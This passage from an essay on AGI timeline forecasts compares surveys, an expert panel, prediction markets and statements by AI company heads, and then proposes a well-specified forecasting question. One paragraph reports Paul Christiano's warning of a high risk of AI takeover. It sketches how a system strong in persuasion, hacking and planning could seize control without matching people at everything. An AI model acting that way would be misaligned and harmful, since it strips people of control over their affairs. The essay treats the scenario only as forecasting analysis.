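The third was badly wrong. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that when AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and it was proved in November 2026, 28 years ahead of that date. The expert panel did better but was still cautious. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance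 that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040.

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected solving a Millennium Prize problem and installing the electrical wiring in a house to be among the last tasks AI would be able to do. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, but the best language models still can't load a washing machine. So researchers were wrong about the order as well as the speed of progress. This is a serious problem for any forecast about "all" tasks, because researchers have not been good at identifying which tasks will take AI longest.

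Todd scored many other forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters were the least accurate, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd has a stake in this conclusion, because he argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he includes his own mistakes, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

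Forecasts of measured scores a year or less ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on four of the five benchmarks it discusses and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a cybersecurity test. Even short forecasts can go out of date quickly. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic.

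### What the panel's 2050 means

In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the panel defined it, would exist before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%, rather than 50%. By 2065 it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, so the chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median expert for one answer may not be the median expert for the other.

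For this question, AGI arrives when more than half of the panel's members agree that it exists. This avoids testing thousands of tasks, but forecasters must partly predict what other experts will say, and those experts' understanding of the definition could change. A footnote to the announcement already describes the target as beating "the top human performance", which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

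The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to handle all office occupations, but not all the tasks in each one. A system could qualify without doing the hardest tenth of an accountant's work, but if it could do only 85% of the tasks in even one office occupation, it would not yet count as AGI. Requiring every occupation may be one reason the panel's forecast date is late.

The definition can't fully explain why the panel, after two and a half more years of rapid progress, gave a slightly later date than the AI Impacts researchers had given in 2023. The panel's target is easier than HLMI in most respects, since it leaves out physical work, allows some failures and lets the machine cost more than a person. It is harder mainly because the machine has to beat a very good professional. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and they may expect slower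 progress.

The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra came out and the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so its members might give earlier dates now. Its next round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline.

### What public figures are predicting

*AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI was "five to 10 years" away. He defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. This definition comes close to requiring a system to match the best specialist in every field. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and listed better long-term memory and learning from a few examples among the gaps.

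Hassabis therefore set a higher standard of ability than the expert panel and gave a date at least 14 years earlier. His standard had no limit on cost, which might account for a few of those years, but the rest must come from his expecting faster progress than the panel did.

Yann LeCun, speaking at the same event, gave no date but claimed that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. LeCun would be right about language models, and Hassabis about the date, if language models stalled and some other design reached human-level intelligence in 2035.

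In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. This is a different kind of forecast, because a takeover does not require machines to match people at everything. A system that excelled at persuasion, hacking and planning might take over even if it could not wire a house. Someone could therefore share Christiano's fear and also accept 2116 as the date for full automation.

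The heads of the other large AI companies have different targets. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that we are already starting to move past human-level AGI. Amodei's prediction about software could come true without Hassabis's AGI, which covers every cognitive ability. So the clash Kahn describes is partly over how close human-level intelligence is, as he says, but the forecasts also predict different things.

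### Definitions or expectations?

Forecasts differ by decades even when researchers answer the same question. In Adamczewski's figures for HLMI, among researchers who said how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the answer was 7 years at the 15th percentile and 50 at the 85th, a gap of 43 years. As a rough comparison, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the median answer by 50 years.

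So the wording and the person seem to matter about equally. The 50-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations suggests that many researchers have no firm view about the date and work one out from whatever the question brings to mind. Differing definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the two questions mean nearly the same thing, so agreeing on a definition of AGI would not fully close it.

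Metaculus is a better example of a real difference in definition. In March 2026 its estimate was September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. A few weeks later the panel's superforecasters gave 2047, conditional on AGI arriving this century. Metaculus users are different people, but they are also generalists who forecast regularly. Much of the 15-year difference probably comes from the target, since passing a set of tests is easier than doing 90% of the work in every office occupation. Sarma and colleagues likewise think that platforms tend to give earlier dates because they need narrow, checkable targets. Expectations have also changed over time. In 2020, Metaculus's estimate for the same question was about 2070.

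Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and the staff of Anthropic the same questions. 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Because both groups saw the same wording, it can't explain this difference, though some people may have only a vague idea of what wins a Nobel Prize. The staff know more than most people about the progress AI is going to make, but they also chose to work for a company whose success depends on that progress.

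The other main result is harder to interpret. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Both groups answered the same question, but "your work" means programming for many people at Anthropic and lifting patients or laying bricks for many other people. So the groups could give very different answers even if they agreed about what AI will be able to do.

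Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement, and that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. The evidence supports this. They also distinguish when a capability first exists from when people use it widely and when it changes society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

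### A question that someone could settle

Some forecasts don't define what they predict. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. His rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. Lee points out that this rule doesn't help grade a prediction with no conditions.

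A good forecasting question would start from a fixed list of tasks, such as the 2025 version of the US catalogue O*NET. It would specify whether physical tasks count, which workers the machine has to match, how good its results must be, and whether one system must do every task or a different system may do each one. It would also limit the cost and the amount of human help. An independent group could then draw a secret sample of tasks and have experienced workers mark the results without knowing who or what produced them.

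Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried something like this on a small scale in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The best models averaged 65%. This is more informative about office work than a score on a puzzle, but an average can hide complete failures. The question therefore needs to specify a pass mark for each task as well as the share of tasks that a machine must pass.

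Forecasters could then give separate dates for when machines will pass half of the tasks, 90%, 99% and all of them, along with the chance that machines never reach each threshold. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to pass 90% of the tasks by 2032 but the last one only in 2090. She could name the tasks she expects machines to pass last, and others could check her choices before 2090.
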